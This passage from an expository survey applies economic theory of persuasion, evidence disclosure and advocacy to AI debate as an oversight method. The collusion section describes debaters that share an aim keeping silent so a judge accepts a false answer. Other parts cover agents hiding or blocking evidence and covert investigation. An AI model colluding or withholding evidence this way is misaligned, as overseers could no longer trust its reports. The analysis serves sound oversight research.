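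The limit can disappear if the candidates move in turn. The first can reveal its estimate, the second can propose the best policy given both estimates, and the voter can always elect the second. But Kartik and colleagues point out that this may not be the only equilibrium. In another, the voter always elects the first candidate, and the second, which cannot win with any policy, proposes the worst one. The voter then benefits from only one candidate's information.

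### What can favour the truth

In the benchmark, being right doesn't help a debater win. That changes if the judge can check some claims, if the truth is easier to argue for, or if the judge already knows something about the question. Whether the debaters care slightly about the decision itself may also matter.

Checkable claims help because a debater who is right can show evidence that a liar doesn't have. In a voting example in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), two politicians with directly opposed interests choose how much information to give voters. In every equilibrium the voters learn everything, even though one of the politicians would prefer to reveal nothing if acting alone. Full information leaves most of these voters worse off because they disagree about what they want, a problem a single judge doesn't have.

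Even when it can't be proved, a true account may be easier to produce than a false one. Glazer and Rubinstein (2024), in *Magical Implementation*, describe a student who receives a whispered message during an exam. One supervisor, who dislikes the student, says the message was "α = 3". Another, who likes the student, says it was "Solve the equation α + 1 = 4 first". Neither has seen the exam, which does contain that equation. The friendly supervisor's account is more credible, because the hostile one could have heard the equation and solved it, while the friendly one could hardly have guessed the equation from its solution.

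Glazer and Rubinstein's method works for two parties who both know the facts and both claim the same prize, a case in which they say standard methods based on Nash equilibrium cannot succeed. But the method assumes that the parties don't think strategically about how the judge will compare their stories. Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge that a party who understood the method might do better with a different lie. Debaters trained to win would have an incentive to look for such a lie.

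A judge with some knowledge of its own can do much better when the debaters choose their answers. Suppose the judge has a hunch that is right 80% of the time and that the debaters cannot see. Suppose also that it treats disagreement as no evidence either way. The hunch is strong enough to outweigh the judge's initial 70% confidence in yes, so the judge follows it whenever the debaters disagree. An honest debater then beats a liar 80% of the time, so both debaters tell the truth and the judge is always right. If the hunch were right only 65% of the time, it would be too weak to change the verdict, and both debaters would say yes. Kartik and colleagues cite a similar result by Laslier and Van de Straeten, who found that candidates in an election can reveal everything they know if voters' own information is precise enough.

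When the debaters are assigned answers, the judge's hunch is useful but the debate still adds nothing. Kattwinkel and colleagues' model doesn't include a hunch, but a short argument extends their conclusion to this case. Suppose Alice always argued as she would if yes were right, and Bob always argued as he would if no were right. The judge would hear the same arguments whichever answer was right, so it would have only its hunch to go on. In equilibrium, the debater who is wrong must do at least as well as it would by arguing this way. The judge is therefore right at most 80% of the time, which is how often its hunch alone is right.

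When debaters are assigned their answers, a slight concern for the outcome makes no difference as long as each still wants to win. When they choose their answers, it can break a tie between lying and telling the truth. If both debaters are lying and the judge settles disagreements with a fair coin, a debater who switches to the truth still wins half the time. But the judge now adopts the right answer half the time instead of never, so even a slight preference for the right answer makes the debater switch. A slight preference for the wrong answer has the opposite effect. If the judge leans towards one side, there is no tie to break, and a small enough concern for the truth won't make up for the wins lost by switching.

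The wish to win can also improve advice from experts who care about the decision. *Motives and Implementation* considers experts who each have imperfect information. If they want only the best decision, every procedure for consulting them has some equilibrium that falls short of it. If each also wants its own recommendation accepted, there is a procedure whose only equilibrium outcome is the best decision.

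### Odd and even numbers of debaters

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) combines the ease of arguing for the truth and a slight concern for the outcome in one model. The debaters all know the truth and announce their answers in turn, each having heard the earlier ones. If they all agree, the judge adopts that answer and picks a winner at random. If they disagree, each debater presents one piece of evidence for its answer in every round. The judge then adopts the answer it finds most likely and picks a winner at random from those who gave it.

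The judge takes the evidence at face value, ignoring that the debaters selected it. Each answer starts with a score equal to the logarithm of the judge's initial probability for it. Each piece of evidence for an answer adds 1 to its score if the answer is false and 1 + λ if it is true, so λ measures how much easier the truth is to support. A debater receives 1 for winning, plus a small amount ε if the judge is right. Either λ or ε can be negative.

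With two debaters, the result depends on λ. Suppose the judge is 70% confident in "yes", the truth is "no" and λ is 0.1. The "yes" side starts ahead by the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, about 0.85. If the debaters disagree, the "no" side gains 0.1 in each round and takes the lead in the ninth, so it wins any debate of at least nine rounds.

If the first debater says yes, the second can say no and win for certain. If the first says no, the second wins half the time by agreeing and loses by saying yes. The first debater can foresee this and says no. The second agrees, so both tell the truth and there is no debate.

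If λ is −0.1, the same reasoning leads both debaters to the false answer. If λ is zero, no amount of evidence overcomes the judge's initial lean, and both debaters say yes whatever the truth is. A small ε does not affect what the debaters do in any of these cases.

With three debaters, a small λ no longer matters. Two debaters present about twice as much evidence as one, so in a long enough debate the majority wins. If the first two disagree, the third decides the outcome, and it will share the win with one other debater whichever side it joins. Its choice therefore depends on ε. If ε is slightly negative, each debater prefers the judge to be wrong. A first debater who tells the truth will then lose, because the second can give the false answer and count on the third to join it. All three therefore give the false answer.

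Sornwanee proves that this pattern holds for any number of debaters, when there are two possible answers, λ and ε are small and the debate is long enough. The two theorems cover the cases where λ and ε pull in opposite directions:

| | Even number of debaters | Odd number of debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is easier to support; debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong | All tell the truth | All give the false answer |
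| Truth is harder to support; debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right | All give the false answer | All tell the truth |

Adding a third debater as a safeguard could therefore turn a truthful debate into a false one. The exact pattern depends on the debaters answering in turn and the judge simply adding up evidence, so it may not carry over to real debates. Using two debaters still has a practical advantage, because a designer can estimate how much easier the truth is to defend by assigning true and false answers and counting the wins, as many of the experiments discussed later do. A slight preference about the outcome would be much harder to detect. But even λ may vary between questions, and Sornwanee notes that some true answers may have little evidence to support them.

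### Copies of one model

All of this assumes that the debaters know the truth and that their interests are opposed. Using two copies of one model puts both assumptions in doubt. Irving and colleagues suggest copies because the debaters should be equally strong. If Alice is much more capable than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. But copies are likely to make the same mistakes. If two debaters are each wrong about 10% of yes-or-no questions, they are both wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they share all their errors. In the second case, the judge learns no more from their agreement than from one debater's answer.

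Measurements suggest that copies are closer to the second case. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, on four sets of rough numerical estimates, the errors in two answers from the same small model had correlations between 0.73 and 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for two different models. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that, in tasks that required working out what a teammate knows, copies fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Much of this was because some cases were hard for every model, and replacing one of the copies with a different model would not fix that.

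Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, but also when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. In the estimation study, none of the thousands of mixed teams did significantly better than the best team of copies of a single model.

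Discussion can make matters worse. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three agents became more likely to agree unanimously on a wrong answer after discussing a question. In the estimation study, discussion removed between 61% and 93% of the spread in a team's answers but made them only 2% to 8% more accurate than a single agent's. These agents were trying to reach a joint answer, whereas a debater rewarded for finding mistakes has a reason to keep looking. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that was the same model as the solver it criticised, and it still kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer. A copy can catch reasoning errors it is able to recognise, but it won't challenge a false belief it shares with the solver.

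Collusion is a different problem, in which the debaters know the truth and keep quiet. Two debaters who care only about winning a zero-sum game can't gain from colluding, because any deal that helps one hurts the other. Collusion becomes possible if they also share an aim. Suppose Alice gives a false answer that both debaters would like the judge to act on. If Bob agrees, he wins half the time and the judge adopts the answer. If he objects, he wins 80% of the time and the judge adopts the answer only 20% of the time. Objecting gains him 0.3 of a win but makes the false answer 80 percentage points less likely to succeed, so he will stay silent if its success is worth more to him than 0.375 of a win. Bob is then no check on Alice, just as a second adviser is no check on a first who is biased in the same direction. Holland and colleagues point out that debaters may pursue other aims through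 their arguments even when the verdict is correct.

Well-meant changes to the rewards can also give the debaters a shared interest. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for being honest, but without an independent definition of honesty, both could collect the reward by telling consistent lies. Penalising both when the judge is confused has a similar flaw. Suppose pointing out a subtle error raises Bob's chance of winning from 50% to 55% if the judge follows the point, but one time in ten it confuses the judge and both debaters lose. Bob's overall chance is then 49.5%, so he does better to say nothing.

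With zero-sum rewards, training should work against collusion, because a debater that stays silent gives up reward it could have won. But training can reinforce objections only if the model sometimes makes them, so collusion could persist if both copies consistently avoid objecting. Buhl and colleagues' safety case relies on models exploring such alternatives. They call this reliance a major gap and say very little is known about how serious the problem is or how to prevent it.

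## Claims the judge can check

The discouraging results so far concern claims that the judge cannot check. If an expert can hold back facts but cannot fake them, the judge may learn everything, even from a single expert with an extreme bias.

### One expert who can withhold but cannot lie

The standard argument comes from *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981). Suppose a town is buying a pump for its flood barrier. The pump will last 2, 6 or 10 years, each equally likely, and the seller has a test certificate that proves how long. The town pays £1,000 for every year it expects the pump to last. The seller wants the highest price regardless of the pump's actual lifespan. The seller can show the certificate or withhold it, but cannot forge one.

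1. If no seller ever showed a certificate, the town would expect 6 years and pay £6,000. A seller with a 10-year pump would therefore show the certificate and collect £10,000.
2. The town now knows that a silent seller has a 2-year or a 6-year pump, so it pays £4,000. A seller with a 6-year pump does better by showing the certificate.
3. Only sellers with 2-year pumps are left. The town treats silence as proof of a 2-year pump and pays £2,000.

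Economists call this process unravelling. Vague claims unravel too. Grossman imagines boxes that hold up to 100 apples, sold by someone who can print any true statement on the label. "At least six apples" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport it. A buyer who can tell when something is missing responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts. The salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

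The pump seller wants the same thing whatever the facts are, so the town would learn nothing from cheap talk. The town learns the truth because what the seller can prove depends on the facts.

### When silence is hard to read

Unravelling happens only if each seller with a better-than-average pump gains from proving its quality. Lipman (2023) explains in *Hotelling Lectures* that this condition fails in some yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the price is fixed at £5,000 and the town decides only whether to buy. An average pump is worth £6,000, so the town is willing to buy from a silent seller. Even a seller with a 10-year pump gains nothing by showing the certificate, so the town has no reason to suspect a seller who stays silent. One time in three, the town pays £5,000 for a pump worth £2,000. In another equilibrium, the town insists on seeing a certificate and never makes this mistake, but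 the parties may not settle on that equilibrium.

A debate judge also chooses between two options, so this version is closer to debate than the one with a flexible price. A competing supplier solves the problem if it wants the sale to fail and has a copy of the certificate, because it will produce the copy whenever the pump is a 2-year one. The town can then safely buy whenever the rival stays silent, and the town doesn't need to be sceptical. Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1986 that conflicting interests can protect unsophisticated judges more generally.

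Silence is also ambiguous if the expert may have nothing to show. Suppose the price is flexible again, but half of all sellers have no certificate, whatever the quality of their pumps, and cannot prove that they lack one. These sellers' pumps last 6 years on average. Another sixth of all sellers have a certificate for a 2-year pump and hide it. The average among silent sellers is 5 years, so the town pays them £5,000. The sellers hiding certificates receive £3,000 too much, and those with no certificate receive £1,000 too little on average. An overseer faces the same difficulty when an AI system reports that it found no evidence of a problem. Silence is even harder to interpret if presenting evidence takes money or effort.

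When debaters can show evidence, a second AI system that has read the same material can help the judge, because each system can show what the other left out. This shared knowledge was a drawback when the judge could check nothing.

In other settings, no expert gains from revealing everything. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, give the example of a buyer who can prove how much a product is worth to her. If she does, the seller will charge her that amount. They found that the equilibria in such cases range from full disclosure to no disclosure.

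So far the expert's evidence has been fixed, but an AI system often gathers its own, and its overseer may not see which tests it ran. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies an expert who investigates in secret and at no cost. In one example, the judge initially gives a claim a 25% chance of being true, and the expert wants to raise that estimate as much as possible. The expert can prove only that the investigation put the chance at 50% or more. If the judge took this proof to mean 80%, the expert could secretly choose a less demanding investigation and obtain the same proof more often. An investigation that ends at either 0% or 80% reaches 80% only 31% of the time, while one that ends at either 0% or 50% reaches 50% half the time. In equilibrium, the expert chooses the second investigation and the judge takes the proof to mean 50%.

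Escudé shows that the expert investigates fully if it can prove only that the claim is certainly true. An overseer who gives credit for suggestive results may therefore get nothing stronger, although demanding conclusive proof would work less well if investigating took a lot of resources.

### Two experts who can refute each other

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, showed that experts who want opposite things don't have to prove every relevant fact. The judge needs little proof, because one of the experts will always want to correct a mistaken conclusion.

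Lipman illustrates this with two lawyers arguing over damages. The claimant's lawyer wants a large award and the defence lawyer wants a small one. The claimant's lawyer has no evidence, and the defence lawyer can prove only that the damages do not equal one particular figure. The claimant's lawyer names a figure first. The judge accepts it unless the defence lawyer refutes it, in which case the judge accepts whatever figure the defence lawyer names instead.

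Suppose the true damages are £40,000. If the claimant's lawyer asks for £60,000, the defence lawyer proves this wrong and says the damages are zero, and the judge awards nothing. The claimant's lawyer does better by asking for £40,000, which nobody can refute. The judge reaches the right figure without knowing what range is plausible or exactly what either lawyer wants. Krishna and Morgan's minister, by contrast, had to know the official's exact bias to decide which of his corrections to believe.

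The order matters because, if the lawyers spoke at the same time, the defence lawyer would have to choose a figure to disprove without knowing which one the claimant's lawyer would name.

This is close to what Irving and colleagues hope for when they say that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The example assumes an extreme version, in which every false figure has a short refutation and the opponent always has it. Suppose instead that the defence lawyer can find the refutation only 80% of the time, and that the largest possible award is £100,000. A claimant's lawyer who asks for the maximum then gets £20,000 on average. Telling the truth is better if the real damages are £40,000, but worse if they are £10,000. Refutation deters lies only when the liar has something to lose, and a debater assigned the wrong answer has little to lose because it would probably be beaten if it were honest.

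*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) gives general conditions under which several parties with checkable information will reveal all of it. In the equilibria it describes, everyone assumes that an unexpected announcement came from one particular type of speaker, much as the town assumes that a silent seller has a 2-year pump.

Each expert also needs to be free to disclose evidence alone. Lipman describes a model by Onuchic and Ramos in which two colleagues each want to be thought capable, and one document shows how capable both of them are. If either can release it, all the evidence comes out. If both must agree, either can block it without the judge seeing who did, so the judge can infer less about each of them from the document's absence. Two AI agents that both have to approve a joint report would be able to block evidence in this way, unlike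 two debaters who each speak for themselves.

### When the judge can hear only part of the evidence

Even if every fact can be proved, the judge may not have time to hear them all. Lipman discusses a model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a product has several features, each good or bad, and the seller can demonstrate only one. If the seller picks a good feature at random, the buyer learns only that the product has at least one good feature. But if the buyer expects to see the first good feature on an agreed list, a seller who demonstrates the fourth also reveals that the first three are bad.

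*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) applies similar reasoning to debates. A judge must decide for Alice or Bob based on five aspects of a case. Each aspect favours one of them and all count equally, so the right verdict is for whoever has at least three. Alice and Bob know which side each aspect favours. Each can prove that an aspect is in their favour, but cannot misrepresent one or point to one that favours the other side. The judge has time for only two arguments. With time for three, the judge could ask Alice to prove that three aspects favour her, and rule for her if she did.

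The five aspects have 32 possible combinations. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that give the wrong verdict in the fewest of them.

If Alice alone speaks and wins by making any two arguments, she wins wrongly in the ten cases where exactly two aspects favour her. The judge can instead require both arguments to come from the same group, either aspects 1, 2 and 3 or aspects 4 and 5. If three aspects favour Alice, at least two must be in the same group, so she never loses wrongly. She wins wrongly in only four cases, and no other rule for a single speaker does better.

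If each side makes one argument without hearing the other's, the best possible rule produces a total of five wrong verdicts. One rule that achieves this arranges the aspects in a circle and gives Alice the win unless the aspect Bob cites is next to the one she cites. Each side then has an even chance of winning in ten cases, which counts as five wrong verdicts.

**One after the other.** If Alice makes one argument and Bob answers with one, the judge can get the total down to three by using this rule:

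| Alice argues that this aspect favours her | Bob wins only if he shows that this one favours him |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose only aspects 1, 4 and 5 favour Alice. Bob could answer 1 or 4 with aspect 2, so she argues aspect 5. Only 1 or 4 can answer that, and Bob has neither, so she rightly wins. If only aspects 1 and 4 favour her, Bob can answer whichever she argues, and she rightly loses. The rule fails in three cases. Alice wrongly wins when only aspects 1 and 2 or only aspects 3 and 4 favour her, and she wrongly loses when only aspects 1, 3 and 5 do.

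The rule works because Bob's reply has to answer Alice's argument. If Bob could reply with any aspect that favoured him, he would win unless all five aspects favoured Alice, and the judge would be wrong in 15 cases. Under the rule in the table, if Alice argues aspect 1 and Bob replies with aspect 3, the judge can infer that aspect 2 doesn't favour Bob. The judge then learns about three aspects from one argument by each side.

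As a result, neither of aspects 1 and 3 answers the other, so whichever comes up first wins. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule treats some pair of aspects this way, even though all the aspects are equally important and unrelated.

People seem to reason similarly. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had just proved that it had got worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply with proof of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any other city. When a different group had to reply to the same claim about Amsterdam, 78% chose Brussels. Geography is irrelevant to the question, but replying to Bangkok with Brussels suggests that education has not improved in Manila.

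Sequential debate loses its advantage if the rule has to be simple. If the judge can refer only to whether a city is in the Far East, the best rule for sequential debate requires the second speaker to reply with a city from the same group as the first speaker's, and it produces seven wrong verdicts. Asking one speaker for two cities from the same group produces four. A computer program could easily apply the more complicated table, but human judges might not keep to it.

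Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a procedure that makes no mistakes. Alice lists three aspects that she says favour her, without proving any of them, and Bob wins if he can prove that one of them favours him. If Alice really has three, she lists them and Bob has no reply. If she has fewer, at least one aspect on her list must favour Bob. The judge has to check only one fact. Glazer and Rubinstein set this procedure aside because they wanted to study how arguments and counterarguments relate. However, it is the closest of their procedures to AI debate, in which a debater can assert anything and its opponent can challenge any part of it.

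### Choosing a winner by a published rule

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study the choice of rule more generally, with AI debate in mind. The judge announces how each pair of arguments will affect the verdict. The debaters, who want only to win, then simultaneously choose one argument each. An argument can consist of several pieces of evidence, but the facts limit which arguments each debater can make.

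In the main example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have tended to come with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists, one on each side, know all the cases. The politician has time to check four cases from each, and an economist who submits a case that doesn't support their side loses at once.

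Both economists can easily find four genuine cases, so the politician learns nothing from eight true examples alone. But the economist with 32 cases has far more to choose from, and the politician can test for this by asking for examples that meet an arbitrary condition. Heckett and Conitzer suggest favouring examples from countries with seven-letter names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more cases is more likely to have examples that fit.

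A random ranking does the same thing more systematically. Suppose the politician puts the cases in random order, publishes the order, and rules for whichever economist produces the higher-ranked case. Each of the 40 cases is equally likely to rank highest, and 8 of them belong to the wrong side, so the wrong side wins 20% of the time.

Ranking sets of four cases works much better. The economist with 32 cases can make 35,960 sets of four, and the economist with 8 can make only 70. If the politician ranks every possible set at random, the wrong side has the highest-ranked available set about 70 times in 36,030, or 0.2% of the time. The figure would be 5.3% with pairs and 1.1% with sets of three. Each economist submits their highest-ranked set whatever the other does, so neither needs to know what evidence the other has.

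The improvement is smaller when the evidence is more evenly divided. If the cases split 22 to 18, ranking single cases picks the wrong side 45% of the time, and ranking sets of four still picks it 29% of the time.

If each economist knows which cases the other has, the politician can do better still. For each economist, the politician randomly marks each possible set with a probability of about 0.45%. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and for every pair of marked sets the politician tosses a coin in advance to decide which would win. The economist with 32 cases will have about 162 marked sets on average, while the one with 8 will usually have none. If the economist with 8 cases does have one, the other can almost certainly find a marked set that beats it. Heckett and Conitzer calculate that a rule of this kind can keep the chance of a wrong verdict to at most 35 in a million.

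The paper also proves more general bounds for cases where the side that should win always has at least m arguments available and the other side has at most n.

- **If the debaters may not know each other's evidence**, a random ranking can keep the error down to n/(m + n). For any such m and n, there are debates in which no rule has an error below n/(2m), so in those debates the ranking is within a factor of two of the best possible rule.
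- **If the debaters know each other's evidence**, the lowest possible error falls much faster as m/n grows, eventually faster than one divided by any fixed power of m/n.

What the debaters know about each other can matter more than how much evidence they have. In one example, three arguments beat each other like rock, paper and scissors. Each side has one argument, and the side that should win always has the one that beats its opponent's, so a judge who follows the rules of the game is always right. If the side that should win has all three arguments instead, it no longer knows which one its opponent has, and Heckett and Conitzer show that the judge will be wrong at least one time in six, whatever rule the judge uses.

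Given a full description of the possible situations, a computer can calculate the error of any proposed rule reasonably quickly. Finding a perfect rule is harder. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a rule with no errors exists is NP-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in all large cases. In realistic debates, the full description may itself be too large to write down. A designer would have to settle for a rule that is good enough, such as a random ranking.

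A more serious limitation is that these rules measure how much evidence each side has, which is useful only if the side with more evidence is right. If the 32 cases are misleading, perhaps because journals prefer to publish surprising results, ranking sets of four will pick the wrong side 99.8% of the time. A debater could also try to inflate its count by presenting one study as ten separate findings. To prevent this, the judge would need to define what counts as a separate piece of evidence and have a way to enforce that definition.

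### Quotations, code and forecasts

Grossman distinguishes between claims that an outsider can easily check and those that are too vague to check. An outsider can verify a diamond's weight but not a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, partly because it is unclear what "best" means. Real AI debates contain both kinds of claim.

Quotations fit the models well because a program can confirm that a passage appears in a document. Several of the experiments discussed later rely on this check. A genuine quotation can still mislead if the next sentence reverses its meaning, but the opponent can quote that sentence. As with the pump, selective disclosure is much less effective when a rival has the same document.

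It is usually easier to prove that a program has a fault than to prove that it has none. Lipman illustrates this kind of asymmetry with a pianist, who can prove that she can play by playing. Someone who can't play has no way to prove it, since a pianist could also refuse to play. Similarly, a debater can prove that a program has a fault by giving an input that makes it fail, but passing a thousand tests doesn't prove that it has none. One debater can still claim that the program is correct and leave the other to look for a failure, much as the claimant's lawyer names a figure and the defence tries to refute it. How far the judge can trust the claim then depends on how well the opponent searches.

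Calculations are similar. The judge can repeat any single step, and one wrong step is enough to refute the calculation as a proof. A long calculation may have more steps than the judge can check, in which case catching an error depends largely on whether the opponent can find it.

Judgements fit much less well, even when they rest on checkable facts. An overseer can confirm from an agent's logs that it computed hundreds of statistics before choosing one to analyse, but cannot tell from the logs whether this makes the agent's conclusion unsound. Glazer and Rubinstein avoid this problem by giving all five aspects equal weight, and Heckett and Conitzer by assuming that the judge knows which side should win in each possible situation. In many real disputes, the two sides agree on the facts but disagree about how much each one matters.

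Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, though debaters can show evidence from similar past cases. Grossman's work on warranties suggests a partial remedy. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but can easily see whether it breaks down. If the seller offers less than a full warranty, the buyer can infer that the seller expects trouble. A developer could similarly hold back part of a debater's reward until the outcome is known. This would help little with forecasts about the distant future, because training cannot wait that long. It would also fail for many forecasts about proposals the judge rejects, because nobody would learn what would have happened.

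## The cost of finding and presenting evidence

In the models so far, the experts already have their evidence and can present it for free. Usually someone has to look for evidence first, and both searching and presenting take time and money. What the judge learns then depends on whether the experts think the effort is worthwhile, and a rival can strengthen or weaken an expert's incentive to make it.

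### Why pay two advocates

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason for hiring two advocates for opposite causes instead of one neutral investigator. It assumes that the employer can base pay on the final decision but not on the evidence, which is hard to describe in a contract. Conflicting pieces of evidence then cancel out, as *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains. An investigator who finds a strong case on both sides earns the same as one who finds nothing.

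Suppose the minister can raise the flood budget, cut it or leave it alone. Searching for evidence for raising it costs £1,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. Searching for evidence for cutting it has the same cost and chance of success, and the two searches are independent. The minister changes the budget only if all the evidence supports the same change.

A single investigator receives a bonus if the budget changes. Searching on one side earns the bonus 60% of the time. Searching on both sides earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. The second search costs another £1,000 and makes the bonus less likely, so no bonus is large enough to justify it. Paying for an unchanged budget doesn't help, because the easiest way to earn that money is to do nothing.

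Now suppose the minister hires two advocates. One looks only for a case for raising the budget and earns a bonus only if it goes up. The other does the same for cuts. If both search, each earns the bonus when its own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time. To cover the £1,000 cost of a search, the bonus w must satisfy 0.24w ≥ £1,000, so £4,167 is enough. Each advocate then earns £1,000 on average, so the minister pays only what the two searches cost.

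If each search succeeds only 30% of the time, a single investigator will do both searches for a large enough bonus. But the minister would have to pay £3,500 on average, compared with £2,000 for two advocates.

The advantage disappears if the minister can pay for evidence directly. One investigator would then do both searches for £1,667 per successful find. Similarly, some AI developers can use a program to confirm that an input makes some software fail, so they can reward each failure found and don't need an opponent to motivate the search. The argument for advocates is stronger when the only available reward is a verdict on the whole case.

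This economic model is the closest to AI debate because the advocates care about their pay, not the budget. One difference is that neither advocate earns anything if the budget stays the same, whereas a debate always has a winner.

Beniers and colleagues remove much of this difference by letting the advocates search twice. If one finds evidence in the first period, the other can at best keep the budget unchanged, and it will stop searching unless it is paid for that outcome too. In the cheapest contract that keeps both searching, an advocate earns two units if the decision goes its way, one if the budget stays the same and none if it loses. The two payments always total two units, so one advocate's gain is the other's loss, as in a debate where a tie gives each side an even chance of winning.

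This contract is expensive for the minister. If a search succeeds 60% of the time in the first period and 30% of the time in the second, each unit must be worth £3,333, and each advocate earns £1,933 more than its searches cost. Beniers and colleagues show that having the advocates search in turn reduces these excess payments, because the minister can set the second advocate's pay after seeing what the first one found. But the process then takes longer or involves less searching. An AI developer has less reason to worry about large rewards, since the reward in training is only a number.

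Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side. Suppose the advocate for a higher budget finds a good case for cutting it, while the advocate for cuts finds nothing. The first advocate keeps quiet and the budget stays the same. A neutral investigator would have no reason to hide the same finding.

### Two parties or one investigator

Instead of relying on advocates, the judge could investigate the case directly. Lawyers call this the inquisitorial procedure. In the adversarial procedure, the parties present their own cases. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the judge is on average as well informed as the two parties. It is better because the judge can choose who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if neither side proves anything.

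For example, suppose a town says that a pump was faulty when it arrived, and the supplier denies it. Each is equally likely to be right. If the pump was sound, the supplier can prove it 90% of the time. If it was faulty, the town can prove it only 30% of the time. When neither side has proof, the pump was probably faulty, because the supplier could usually have proved that a sound pump was sound. The judge therefore puts the burden of proof on the supplier and is wrong only 5% of the time.

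A judge who investigated alone and learned the truth 60% of the time, the average for the two parties, would guess in the other 40% of cases and get half of them wrong, for an error rate of 20%. In this example, relying on the parties produces fewer errors only because one is much better informed than the other. If each could prove its case 60% of the time, the judge could infer nothing from silence, and the error rate would again be 20%. Shin (1996), in a working paper with the same title, traced the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last.

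Other comparisons are less favourable to competition. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared a judge who weighs the most favourable piece of evidence from each side with an investigator who averages all the evidence. When evidence was costly, neither procedure was always better. Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, found that advocates put in more effort, but that either system can be more accurate, depending on the circumstances.

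More effort is not always useful. Parisi (2000), in *Rent-Seeking through Litigation*, treats a lawsuit as a contest in which each side chooses how much to spend to maximise its own return. In the simplest such contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each side then spends a quarter of what the win is worth and still wins half the time. Two AI debaters could waste computation in the same way.

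Unequal resources are another problem. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, point out that what each party spends in an adversarial procedure depends largely on its wealth, which can make justice very unequal. An AI developer can avoid this more easily than a court can, by giving both debaters the same amount of computation. But equal computation doesn't ensure equal chances if one side's evidence is harder to find.

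### When it costs something to show evidence

Shin's argument relies on the judge being able to interpret silence, which is harder when showing evidence is costly. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) show in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that adding an opponent can leave the judge worse off in that case.

In the model, each expert may have found evidence, which they can show or hide but not fake. The experts' findings are independent given the true answer. One expert may want the judge's probability of "yes" to be as high as possible and the other as low as possible. Showing evidence has a fixed cost.

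In the main example, yes and no are equally likely. Each expert has an 80% chance of finding evidence. Of these findings, 30% settle the question. Each of the rest is only suggestive and would, on its own, move the probability of yes to 70% or 30%. The yes expert's payoff is the judge's final probability of yes, minus 0.36 if the expert shows evidence.

Suppose first that the judge hears only the yes expert, who hides anything that points to no. A judge who hears nothing therefore lowers the probability of yes to about 31%. Showing suggestive evidence for yes raises the probability to 70%, which is worth 0.34 to the expert after the cost. That is slightly more than the 0.31 it gets by staying silent, so it shows the evidence.

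Now add an opponent who wants the judge to believe no.

1. If the yes expert hides its suggestive evidence, the judge's 31% is too low in its view, since it believes that yes is 70% likely.
2. It also knows that an opponent with proof of no would pay to show it. If the opponent shows nothing, the judge will become more confident in yes.
3. Allowing for the chance that the opponent does have proof, the yes expert expects the judge to end up at 34.1% on average. This is slightly better than the 0.34 it would get by showing its evidence, so it stays silent.
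4. The opponent reasons in the same way. Both now hide suggestive evidence, so silence is less suspicious and hiding becomes more attractive still. A judge who hears nothing from either side stays at 50%.

The judge's expected squared error is 0.25 with no advice, 0.186 with one expert and 0.190 with two. Adding the second expert raises the error only slightly, but the judge also loses the benefit that expert should have brought. If showing evidence were free, both experts would show their suggestive findings, and the error would fall to 0.145.

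A lower disclosure cost doesn't always help the judge. If the cost in this example rises from 0.36 to 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the opponent never shows any evidence and the yes expert behaves as if it were alone. The judge's error then returns to 0.186.

The reasoning in the first three steps follows from a theorem in Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, which illustrates it with two people, Anne and Bob. Suppose Anne thinks the answer to a question is 70% likely to be yes and Bob thinks it is 30% likely. Each knows what the other believes, and they agree on how to interpret new evidence. Each then expects new evidence to move the other's estimate, on average, toward their own. If the evidence were certain to reveal the answer, Anne would expect Bob to end up at 100% with probability 0.7 and at 0% with probability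 0.3, which averages to 70%. She would expect weaker evidence to raise his estimate by less.

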